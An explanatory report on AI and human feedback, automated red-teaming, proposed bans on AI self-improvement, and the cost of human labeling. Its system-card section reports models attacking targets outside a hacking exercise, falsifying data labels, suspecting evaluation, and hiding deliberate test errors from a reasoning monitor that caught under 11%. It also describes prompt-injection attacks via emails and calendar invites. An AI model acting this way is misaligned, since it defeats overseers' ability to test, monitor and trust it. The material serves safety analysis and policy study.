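# The safety costs of limiting frontier AI developers to human feedback and human red-teaming

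## How do developers use people and AI to make models safer today?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a model, they do two kinds of safety work. They train the model on judgments about which answers are better, so that it learns, for example, to refuse dangerous requests. They also attack it deliberately to find harmful behavior that the training missed. In the early 2020s, people supplied nearly all of the judgments and most of the attacks, but AI models now supply a large share of both. Several proposals would ban or slow the use of AI to improve AI, and a broadly worded one could require people to do all of this safety work themselves. The effect on safety would depend first on how much of the work AI does now.

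### Training on human preferences

After its first stage of training, a language model can continue a text, but it does not reliably give careful or useful answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train it to do so.

The developer begins by sending the same prompt to the model several times and keeping the different answers. Suppose the prompt is "My smoke alarm chirps all night. How do I make it stop?" One answer is to take the battery out. Another is to replace the battery, because the chirp usually means it is weak and a new one will stop the noise and keep the alarm working. A person, often a contractor with a set of guidelines, reads both and marks the second as better.

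People cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so the developer uses their comparisons to train a second model, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. In the usual formulation, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

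Here r is the reward model's score. If the advice to replace the battery scores 2 and the advice to remove it scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the advice to replace it. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the labelers' choices.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point, so the model maximizes r − β·KL, where r is the reward model's score, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's outputs have moved, and β sets how strongly the penalty counts. Developers add the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a model that optimizes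 too hard against it will find answers that score highly but that no labeler would have chosen. So even in RLHF, a model that learned from people does most of the grading during training.

### Replacing the human comparison

In AI feedback, or RLAIF, an AI model compares the answers instead of a contractor, and the rest of the process can stay the same. The developer gives the model the smoke-alarm prompt, both answers and a written instruction, for instance to prefer the answer that solves the problem without leaving the person in more danger. The AI judge picks the answer that suggests a new battery, and its choice goes into the dataset in place of the contractor's. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of the method, uses a list of written principles as the instructions. A developer can also skip the reward model and have the AI judge score answers directly during reinforcement learning.

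People still have to write the rule and decide what it means in awkward cases, such as when a tenant's landlord has forbidden anyone to touch the alarm. They should also read a sample of the judge's choices, because a judge with a bias, such as favoring long answers, will repeat it across the whole dataset. People also decide whether the finished model is fit for release. Developers can use a programmatic check instead of a human or AI judge when a question has a known answer, but not to decide whether advice about a smoke alarm is responsible. A programmatic check is a fixed test in ordinary code that runs a program or matches a result.

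AI feedback has spread in large part because it is cheaper than human feedback. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes AI-written data as far cheaper than human data and easier to revise between experiments. Models first had to become consistent enough to grade other models' work, which Lambert dates to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Developers rely on AI more for some parts of this work than for others. Lambert judges that AI text has largely replaced human writing for the example answers that models learn to imitate, because strong models write better answers than most people can at scale. Datasets have grown accordingly, from 52,000 prompts in Alpaca in 2023 to more than a million in the later Tülu 3. For preference comparisons, academic studies find that AI preferences perform about as well as human ones, but the frontier companies still treat their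 human preference data as a competitive advantage. This gives them a reason to keep buying it and probably also to publish little about how much they use. In testing, AI judges do much of the scoring, while people still write the benchmarks and establish the correct answers.

### Red-teaming by hand and by machine

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or probing a model to find harmful behavior before others do. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how a human campaign works. Staff first decide which risks matter most for the model, then recruit outside testers with relevant expertise, perhaps a chemist, a security specialist or a speaker of a particular language. They also choose which version to test. Testing an early version without safeguards can reveal dangerous new abilities, but it reveals little about holes in the safeguards the developer plans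 to add. The testers receive an interface, instructions and a format for their reports. Afterward, staff review the examples and decide whether each one breaks an existing policy or exposes a case that no policy covers. This review is harder to delegate than the attacks because it partly involves deciding what the model should do.

In automated red-teaming, an AI model writes the attacks, and often another judges whether they worked. In OpenAI's example, GPT-4T, one of its models at the time, brainstorms things that ChatGPT should refuse to explain, such as how to steal a car. A separate attacker model then practices tricking ChatGPT into explaining them. It earns one reward when moderation models and rules specific to the request indicate that an attack worked, and a second when the attack differs from earlier ones. The second reward was added because older automated attackers tended to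 either repeat a known trick or produce novel attacks that failed.

Most comparisons of human and automated red-teaming focus on speed and coverage. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, describe manual work as slow, costly and inconsistent between testers, and favor a hybrid in which automation widens the search and people direct it. OpenAI, in its account of human testing, adds that as models become more capable, testers need more expertise to judge whether an output is dangerous.

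Testers usually measure an attack's strength by its attack success rate, but they define that rate in different ways. Srivastava and colleagues define it as the share of all probes that draw a bad response, and warn that it varies from session to session and means little if the probes do not suit the application. Other testers count the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts succeeds, which can produce a much higher rate. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed about 14% of the time.

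Developers can keep a successful attack as a test for each new model, or pair it with a safe response and train on the pair. An attack used in training makes a poor test, because a model that passes may have learned to resist only that attack. Developers therefore keep some attacks, or whole attacker models, out of training. A law could make the same distinction by forbidding AI-written attacks in training while allowing them in tests.

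### The division of labor in late 2026

Developers describe these steps in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes using AI in both training and testing. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming agent, to harden it against prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, file or message to try to make a model disobey its user or developer. To test for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get past a model's refusals, OpenAI used attacks written by other AI models. Half of the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. A harder test used held-out attackers that read Astra's replies and changed tactics over several turns.

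Astra resisted attacks better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in both tests. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. Gray Swan, an outside firm that specializes in such testing, used 1,810 curated attacks to estimate the chance that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed in a given scenario. Its estimate was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. The two tests' figures can't be compared directly because the attacks and counting rules differ too much.

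AI also did nearly all the work in the card's largest behavioral test. OpenAI took 54,218 past internal coding tasks and had both models continue each one from the same point. A language model simulated the software tools' responses, and an AI monitor rated the severity of the models' actions from 0 to 4, where 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above, or in 0.063% of tasks, and Sol 73 times. OpenAI also used an AI judge to check the simulation's realism by asking it to distinguish a simulated run from the original. The judge mistook the simulation for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

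OpenAI also drew some of its difficult test requests from human red-teaming and ran a program of internal and external jailbreak testing, though the card's chapter on robustness doesn't say how many testers took part or how many hours they worked. The head counts in the card are for the experts who set the baselines against which OpenAI measures a model. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience supplied the baseline for 108 questions about faulty biology protocols, and 36 experts recruited by SecureBio supplied the baseline for a separate virology test.

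Staff also read transcripts when a number looked odd. A small example comes from a test of whether an AI monitor could tell if Astra had obtained consent before acting. Staff reviewed the monitor's apparent misses and found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader and did not involve hidden reasoning. Without that review, they would have misidentified the problem based on the score.

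Outside organizations provide further human judgment, and they also rely on AI. The UK's AI Security Institute designed difficult hacking exercises in which other language models simulated every tool. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of its 10,000 baseline runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. According to OpenAI, Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and Astra so often noted in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. Collecting more transcripts would not have stopped Astra from suspecting that it was being tested.

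After release, AI monitors check all of Astra's tool use. Inside OpenAI, the same kind of system alerts people, who can stop the work. These monitors have known gaps. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, though it had caught nearly all of Sol's. A monitor that works on one model may therefore fail on its successor, so people have to keep checking how well the monitors work.

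Anthropic's documents suggest that it also uses a mixture of people and AI. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model in two forms, with extra safeguards on Fable in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. In June, Anthropic reported an "automated alignment assessment" of the previous generation, which measured misaligned behavior, including deception and cooperation with a user's misuse. It found a low level in Mythos 5, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November card, lists a report on the model's capabilities by METR, an independent evaluation group. These sources show that AI helps assess alignment and that outsiders help assess capabilities, but not how much of either assessment is done by people and how much by machines.

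Google's practices are harder to link to a single model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and others on jailbreaks and on cheating by the model. For a smaller model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card presents safety results from automated evaluations rather than human evaluation or red-teaming. Google also uses human red-teaming more generally. Google (2025) described internal and external teams with AI assistance, and the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, quotes the company as saying that "trust and safety teams and external raters" red-team the Gemini app. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro listed human preference data among the model's training data, but that was in spring 2025, several generations ago.

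The table below compares these practices with what would be allowed under a broad ban, a rule that only people may provide training feedback and do adversarial testing. The middle column combines the three developers' accounts with Lambert's, so it describes the field and may not match any one company exactly. The ban would still allow programmatic checks, because they involve no AI judge, and monitoring after release, because it is neither training feedback nor adversarial testing.

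| Safety step | Who does it now | Who would do it under a broad ban |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules for good behavior | People | People |
| Comparing or rating answers for training | People and AI judges | People |
| Scoring answers during reinforcement learning | Reward models, AI judges and programmatic checks | People and programmatic checks; reward models trained on human ratings only if the wording allows them |
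| Writing attacks to train on | AI attackers and people | People |
| Attacking the finished model | AI attackers, staff and outside testers | Staff and outside testers |
| Judging whether an attack worked | Mostly AI judges, with human review of samples | People and programmatic checks |
| Setting correct answers and expert baselines | People | People |
| Monitoring after release | AI monitors that alert people | AI monitors that alert people |
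| Deciding whether to release | People | People |

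## Would bans on AI improving AI cover these methods?

The main proposals to restrict AI that improves AI target very capable models, large training runs and automated research. None appears to single out AI feedback or automated red-teaming. Some could still cover these methods, because both use one AI model to improve another and lawmakers have no settled definition of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same.

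### Narrow, middle and broad bans

To protect an email assistant from prompt injection, a developer today might use an AI attacker to write thousands of malicious emails and an AI judge to mark which ones fooled the assistant. The developer would then train the assistant to resist them.

A narrow ban forbids AI systems that run AI development with little human direction. The developer could keep both the attacker and the judge, as long as staff set the goal, reviewed the results and decided what to train on. But it could not hand the project to an AI agent that designed the training, ran it and deployed the new assistant on its own.

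A middle ban forbids AI-written labels, scores and attacks in training. People would have to write the malicious emails and judge the assistant's responses, but an AI attacker could still test the finished product. Suppose that attacker discovers that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations. Staff could write fifty calendar attacks by hand and train the assistant on those, though the idea came from an AI. Anyone drafting a middle ban would have to decide whether such attacks count as AI-written. If they do, the developer has to leave a known vulnerability unfixed; otherwise, the ban mostly adds manual writing.

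Under a broad ban, people would have to do the adversarial testing as well. The developer would learn about the calendar trick only if a human tester thought of it or someone used it after release.

### Rules about what a model can do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in September 2026. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described calls from industry and government at the time for a pause on the most advanced AI. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

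The bill's prohibitions go beyond that definition. In a critical opinion piece for the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen notes that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears in the bill once, without a definition. The bill outlaws any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Any one of six listed traits is enough, and the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company.

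This test depends on a model's abilities, not on how the developer trained it. A weak model could legally be trained entirely on AI labels, but a model that could greatly accelerate AI research would be illegal even if it were trained entirely on human labels. The bill would therefore restrict AI feedback mainly by banning the best judges. Grading a long programming task takes much of the skill that makes a model useful to AI researchers, so the models that give the most useful feedback are among the most likely to have the banned trait. A small moderation model that flags threats would probably stay legal. The status of GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, is less clear, because OpenAI has described its use as a form of self-improvement, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers is another trait the bill lists.

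The number of current models the bill would outlaw depends partly on what "automate" means. Schlangen argues that it already covers today's frontier models, and the sponsors' press release supports this reading by quoting their view that current models can "automate research to build smarter AI." Schlangen also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025, mostly because of AI used in research. That estimate is more relevant to "greatly accelerate" than to "automate". A court could still decide that a model "automates" research only if it carries out the whole process, which would exclude models that only help with parts. On the broadest reading, an ordinary coding assistant might have the trait.

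On any of these readings, the bill would not lead developers to build frontier models with human feedback alone, because a developer could not keep a model with a banned trait whether humans or AI wrote the labels. Human-only safety training would matter most under a law that let companies keep building frontier models but restricted how they did it.

The sponsors' summary mentions neither AI feedback nor red-teaming, and it lists no exemption for safety research, though a one-page summary could easily omit one. It describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. To remove such an ability, someone would have to possess the model, test it and probably retrain it. The agency would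 need a legal way to permit this work, and it would have to decide whether to allow AI judges and attackers.

The penalties could push developers toward human-only work even if no rule required it. According to Sanders and Casar, individuals would face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty". Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A company lawyer unsure whether an AI judge had a listed trait would have good reason to advise against using it.

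Casar also wants a narrower law, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on November 11, he called it an important priority for the new Congress and suggested that Republicans might support it. Reason reports that when asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. That leaves the definition of self-improvement unsettled. If the new bill borrowed the first precursor trait, it would again restrict models by ability. If it defined self-improvement by the absence of human direction, the ban would be narrow. A definition that covered any use of AI to improve AI would include both AI feedback and automated red-teaming, along with a great deal of ordinary programming.

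### Rules about how developers use a new model

A waiting period leaves the model legal but delays some of its uses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and suggests five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

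*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal, which describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end is mundane work that companies have given to AI for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other are models that build their own successors without human intervention or understanding, which he says AI cannot yet do. To draw a line between the two, he would bar developers for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a significantly more capable frontier model to enhance the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen this period substantially.

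Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will keep it out of "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). It can still use the model for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Amodei has said that the delay could grow over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

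Anthropic's voluntary commitment depends on the aim of the research, while the proposed law, as Amodei words it, depends on whether a developer uses the model to enhance capabilities. Suppose Anthropic wanted a two-day-old model to grade how well a future assistant resists malicious emails. The commitment would allow this because the aim is safety. But an assistant that resists malicious emails can also work unattended in more places, and a strict regulator might call that an enhanced capability. The distinction is harder to draw when a developer trains for helpfulness and harmlessness in the same run, with one judge scoring both. Amodei's passage does not mention AI feedback, so a statute based on it would need to settle such cases.

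Even under a strict waiting period, developers could use an earlier model, whose waiting period had ended, to grade answers and write attacks. The rule also seems not to cover the newest model's feedback on its own answers during its training, because the waiting period starts only when training ends. Testing raises fewer difficulties, since attacking a finished model does not in itself make a future one more capable.

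The continued use of older models also explains why forecasters expect waiting periods to cause only modest delays. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI progress might accelerate. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

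Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project itself, estimates the delay to an earlier milestone, the full automation of AI research. Waits of 60 to 90 days on every incremental model improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay it by a median of about two months. Applying the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay it by about two weeks. These estimates come from the same group's modeling, so they do not independently support each other, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain.

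Critics who find the proposal too weak want developers to wait longer or stop. Häggström compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seek an international deal. Lifland also sees more promise than Amodei does in capping the computing power that companies spend on AI research. If the work of AI judges counted toward the limit, such a cap could discourage AI feedback without forbidding it, because human labelers use almost no computing power.

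### Limits on computing power and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit both AI training and research. The institute is a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk.

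The training limits are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are a computer's arithmetic steps. Countries would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit.

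These thresholds would rule out new frontier models but would do little to limit AI feedback directly. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that it reads. A judge with 100 billion active parameters that reads 2,000 tokens per comparison would use about 4 × 10^14 FLOP. A million comparisons would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 4% of the lower threshold and 0.04% of the upper one. Inspectors might not notice the work either. Scher and colleagues propose to begin monitoring chips by checking whether they are running existing models or training new ones, and a judge labeling data would count as running an existing model. To identify AI feedback, inspectors would have to find out what the developer did with the labels.

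The research limits could matter more. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and they describe these restrictions as narrowly targeted. Their concerns include work on AI algorithms. A developer could probably still apply a known feedback method to make a small, approved model more polite. A researcher who invented a better AI judge might have more trouble, because the judge could be used to train models to reason as easily as to refuse requests. Whether the restrictions covered that work would depend on how officials interpreted "advances toward".

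A separate US bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would measure self-improvement without banning it. Under such a law, a developer might have to account for its AI judges and attackers but could keep using them.

The table places the proposals among the three kinds of ban. Most match none of the three exactly, because they restrict something other than the source of feedback and attacks.

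| Proposal | What the rule restricts | Closest kind of ban | What remains open for AI feedback and red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Systems with any of six listed traits | None: it bans models by ability | Which judges and attackers have a listed trait, and how the new agency would treat safety work |
| Casar's planned "skinny bill" | Recursive self-improvement | Narrow, if the definition turns on human direction | Almost everything, until the bill has a definition |
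| Amodei's proposed law | Use of a much stronger new model to enhance future ones, for 60 to 90 days at first | Between narrow and middle, for the newest model only | Whether safety training that also makes a model more useful counts |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Research with a new model aimed at improving capabilities | Weaker than narrow | How Anthropic sorts research with mixed aims |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | None: it limits computing power and research topics | Whether better feedback methods count as restricted research |
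| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Nothing; it measures self-improvement | No ban | The methods stay legal |

A middle or broad ban is therefore hypothetical for now. One could still result if Congress passed a short bill with a loose definition, or if regulators interpreted "self-improvement" to include any AI contribution to training.

### The reward-model problem

A rule against AI scoring could also forbid the standard form of human feedback, because RLHF uses a reward model to score new answers during reinforcement learning. The reward model is a trained neural network, usually built from a language model. A law with the wording "no AI system may score outputs used to train another AI system" would prohibit using the reward model this way, even if people had supplied every rating it learned from.

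Under that wording, people would have to score every answer themselves to keep human judgment in reinforcement learning. They could not do this in advance, because the model writes different answers after each update, so training would repeatedly have to stop and wait for them. Programmatic checks could continue without interruption, but they work only where a fixed test can recognize a good result. Such tests are plentiful in mathematics and programming, so a literal ban might shift reinforcement learning toward those fields and away from judgments about harm. That would reduce human influence over AI behavior, even if legislators wanted to increase it.

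Developers could avoid some of this by training directly on the human comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to reinforcement learning, does so without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the gap between two reward scores with a quantity calculated from the model's own probabilities:

β · [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

Here π(A) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer A, π₀(A) is its probability at the start of training, and β controls how far training may move it. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made the preferred answer, A, four times as likely as before and the rejected answer half as likely. The quantity is then 0.5 × log 8, or about 1.04, and the formula gives a 74% chance that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the model until these predictions fit the choices people made.

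DPO in this form would probably survive a ban on AI scoring, since no second model grades anything. But it learns only from answers that people have already compared. If training gives the model a new bad habit, DPO won't penalize it until people collect new comparisons. A reward model can score the new behavior, though it may score it wrongly.

A more careful law could allow a scoring model if people supplied all the ratings used to train it. This would allow ordinary RLHF but not an AI judge that works from written instructions. The distinction would still be awkward, because the AI judge probably went through RLHF too, so how it judges answers also depends partly on human ratings. The clearest difference is that contractors rated answers for the reward model's particular task, whereas the AI judge applies what it learned elsewhere to a rule it has just been given. Lawmakers would also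 have to decide whether to allow mixed datasets, such as one in which people made 90% of the comparisons and an AI made the rest.

Such a law would be difficult to enforce. A contractor could paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. The label would be a single letter, A or B, just as it would be if the contractor had read both answers carefully. Inspectors could not determine from the dataset alone whether a person had made the choice, so they would have to check how contractors worked, perhaps by supervising them or monitoring their screens.

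## What would it cost to replace AI labels with human ones?

Under a middle or broad ban, a developer would have to pay people for the training judgments it now gets from AI models. The cost is a product of four numbers plus overhead:

cost = items × raters per item × hours per item × hourly pay + management and quality control

A million human judgments can cost from a few million dollars to several hundred million, depending mostly on how long each one takes and who is qualified to make it. Each judgment is of one item, such as a pair of chatbot answers or a transcript of everything an AI agent did on a programming task. Overhead includes recruiting the raters, training them and checking their work.

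### Two worked examples

Suppose a developer needs a million comparisons between short answers. Three people judge each pair, and each spends five minutes on it at $30 an hour. The work takes 250,000 hours and costs $7.5 million in pay, or $7.50 per pair.

The developer pays for three raters because people disagree. Three raters ranked each set of answers in the evaluations for *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of AI and human feedback at Google. Their agreement was between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each rater picks the better answer 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three picks it about 90% of the time.

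Suppose the developer needs judgments on a million long agent transcripts, and each takes an expert two hours to read at $100 an hour. The job would take 2 million hours, or about 1,100 working years at 1,800 hours a year, and cost $200 million. With only one expert per transcript, nobody would catch that expert's mistakes. Using three experts per transcript would take about 3,300 working years and cost $600 million.

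The $30 rate is close to the US average for AI trainers of $31 an hour in early 2026, according to *AI Trainer Salary* by Mercor, which hires contractors to train and test models for AI developers. Other sources differ widely. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 160 US data workers reported a median wage of $15. The job board AITraining.jobs showed a median of $50 across 3,262 advertised rates on its front page, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, on December 5, 2026. Angelo's *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (2026) reports that Mercor claimed an average of $86 on its website. The highest figures come from companies trying to attract applicants, so they may overstate what a typical rater earns.

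For the transcripts, $100 an hour is at the upper end for programmers and low for some other professions. An AITraining.jobs listing from Sovrano AI offered up to $100 an hour for checking whether coding agents had changed software correctly, but the median in the same board's *AI Training Coding Jobs* was $60. Its *AI Training Rate Card* gives a median of $90 for both red-teaming and mathematical or scientific work open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, the median was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The gap probably reflects different work and qualifications as well as different employers.

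Developers also pay the companies that find and manage the raters. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to a financial document described by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026), relaying a story from The Information, so a client pays about $1.50 for every dollar that reaches a contractor. The table applies this markup to every rate, although the true figure will vary by supplier, and excludes the cost of the developer's own staff.

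| Job | Hourly pay | Basis for the rate | Pay alone | Pay plus supplier's markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million comparisons (250,000 hours) | $15 | Survey median, US data workers | $3.75 million | $5.6 million |
| | $30 | Assumed rate | $7.5 million | $11.3 million |
| | $50 | Median advertised rate, all work | $12.5 million | $18.8 million |
| | $86 | Average claimed by Mercor | $21.5 million | $32.3 million |
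| 1 million transcripts (2 million hours) | $60 | Median advertised rate, coding | $120 million | $180 million |
| | $100 | Assumed rate | $200 million | $300 million |
| | $300 | Surge AI's median, law, medicine and finance | $600 million | $900 million |

The time per item is harder to estimate than the pay. Some employers give raters an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those raters told the Communications Workers of America that it was often too short to do the task accurately. If a careful comparison takes ten minutes instead of five, the cost doubles. Unpaid time also keeps current prices down. Two-thirds of the workers surveyed spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for such time. Paying for three more hours would add about 10% to the median paid week of 29 hours.

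### The widening price gap

AI labels were already much cheaper than human ones in 2023. Lee and colleagues estimated both prices for comparing two summaries of a Reddit post. For the AI price, they assumed that GPT-4 would read 830 tokens and write a 61-token explanation, at $0.03 and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. It would judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because AI judges can favor an answer for its position. The cost per comparison was:

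2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.06

The human price came from a Google Cloud labeling service that charged about $0.11 per 50 words. The post and summaries together averaged 304 words, so a human comparison cost $0.67, about eleven times the AI price. The estimate left out the cost of training raters, hiring experts and setting up the AI judge.

The gap has since grown to at least a hundredfold. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI judgment costs less than $0.01. The human price has probably risen partly because the work is harder, since raters now judge much more than summaries of Reddit posts. Lambert's AI price is for GPT-4o, an older model, and a newer judge that reasons at length before answering would cost more. At Lambert's price, an AI judge could make the million short comparisons for less than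 $10,000.

Long transcripts also cost more for an AI to read, but still much less than for experts. If each transcript ran to 100,000 tokens, reading it at GPT-4's 2023 price would cost $3. Reading a million transcripts would cost $3 million, compared with $200 million for the experts. Even if the AI judge read every transcript ten times, the developer would spend $30 million, less than a sixth as much.

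### What developers spend now

A large developer could afford either job. Each major lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on human-generated training data, according to a TIME investigation cited in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, a recruiting company's guide (Lu, 2025). With the supplier's markup, labeling the short comparisons would cost about 1% of that, and labeling the transcripts about 30%.

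PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* puts OpenAI's own forecast for training data lower, at $500 million in 2026, falling to $200 million a year toward the end of the decade. This forecast may not cover the same purchases as the higher figure, because a developer can buy licensed text as well as ratings. If OpenAI's plan assumed that AI-generated data would replace some human data, as PC Gamer suggests it could, a ban would force OpenAI to change that plan.

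Suppliers' sales have risen quickly. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from foundation model developers, according to Zhidongxi. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, put Mercor's annualized revenue at $3 billion by the end of October, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. The Information reported that a competitor, Handshake, had reached nearly $1 billion in annualized revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January.

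These sums are small next to spending on computing. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The transcripts would cost about 0.05% of that, though that spending presumably covers many years and a developer would need new transcripts for each model. Ten such jobs a year would cost $3 billion, as much as all of Mercor's customers were spending at October's rate. Some people in the industry expect labs to buy much more data than this anyway. According to The Decoder, Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that gathering data for the skills models lack will eventually cost the labs over $100 billion.

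Much of the present budget also depends on AI judges for its value. A feature on Mercor's contractors by the Chinese news site iFeng (2026) describes one writer's first project, in which hundreds of people wrote questions a user might ask, ideal answers, and rubrics, which are detailed lists of what makes an answer good. As Lambert describes the method, an AI judge then applies the rubric to the model's answers during training, so an expert can write a rubric once and the judge can use it thousands of times.

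Suppose experts write 10,000 rubrics, each taking three hours at $100 an hour, for a total of $3 million. If the model then writes 1,000 answers for each rubric during training, there are 10 million answers to grade. A ban on AI scoring would still let the developer buy the rubrics, but human experts would have to do the grading instead of a cheaper AI model. At ten minutes per answer and the same hourly rate, that would take about 1.7 million hours and cost about $167 million.

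### What a reward model saves

A reward model lowers the cost of grading because people rate only a sample of answers. Lee and colleagues used about 92,000 human comparisons in their summarization experiment. During reinforcement learning, their model went through roughly 117,000 Reddit posts eight times. At one summary per post on each pass, the reward model scored about 935,000 summaries, or about ten for every human comparison.

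The saving in time was larger still. Although the experiment was small and used a small model, it updated the model about 7,300 times, once after every 128 summaries. If people working around the clock had needed an hour to score each batch, the scores alone would have taken ten months. Hiring more people could shorten each wait but not remove it.

The reward model's training data goes out of date as the model changes. Suppose the raters compared short, blunt answers, and further training leads the model to write long ones with a warning in every paragraph. No rater has compared answers like these, so the reward model has to extrapolate from the blunt ones. It may score the warnings highly because raters liked an occasional caution, and more training will then produce more of them. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". The usual remedy is to collect preferences on the latest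 model's answers and train a new reward model, which they describe as time-consuming.

If a developer refreshed its data with 100,000 new comparisons each week, and three raters each spent five minutes on every pair, the rating would take 25,000 hours a week. That is 625 people working full time, at a cost of $750,000 a week, or $39 million a year, before overhead. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but it would also have to collect the answers, send them to raters, check the ratings and retrain the reward model within the week.

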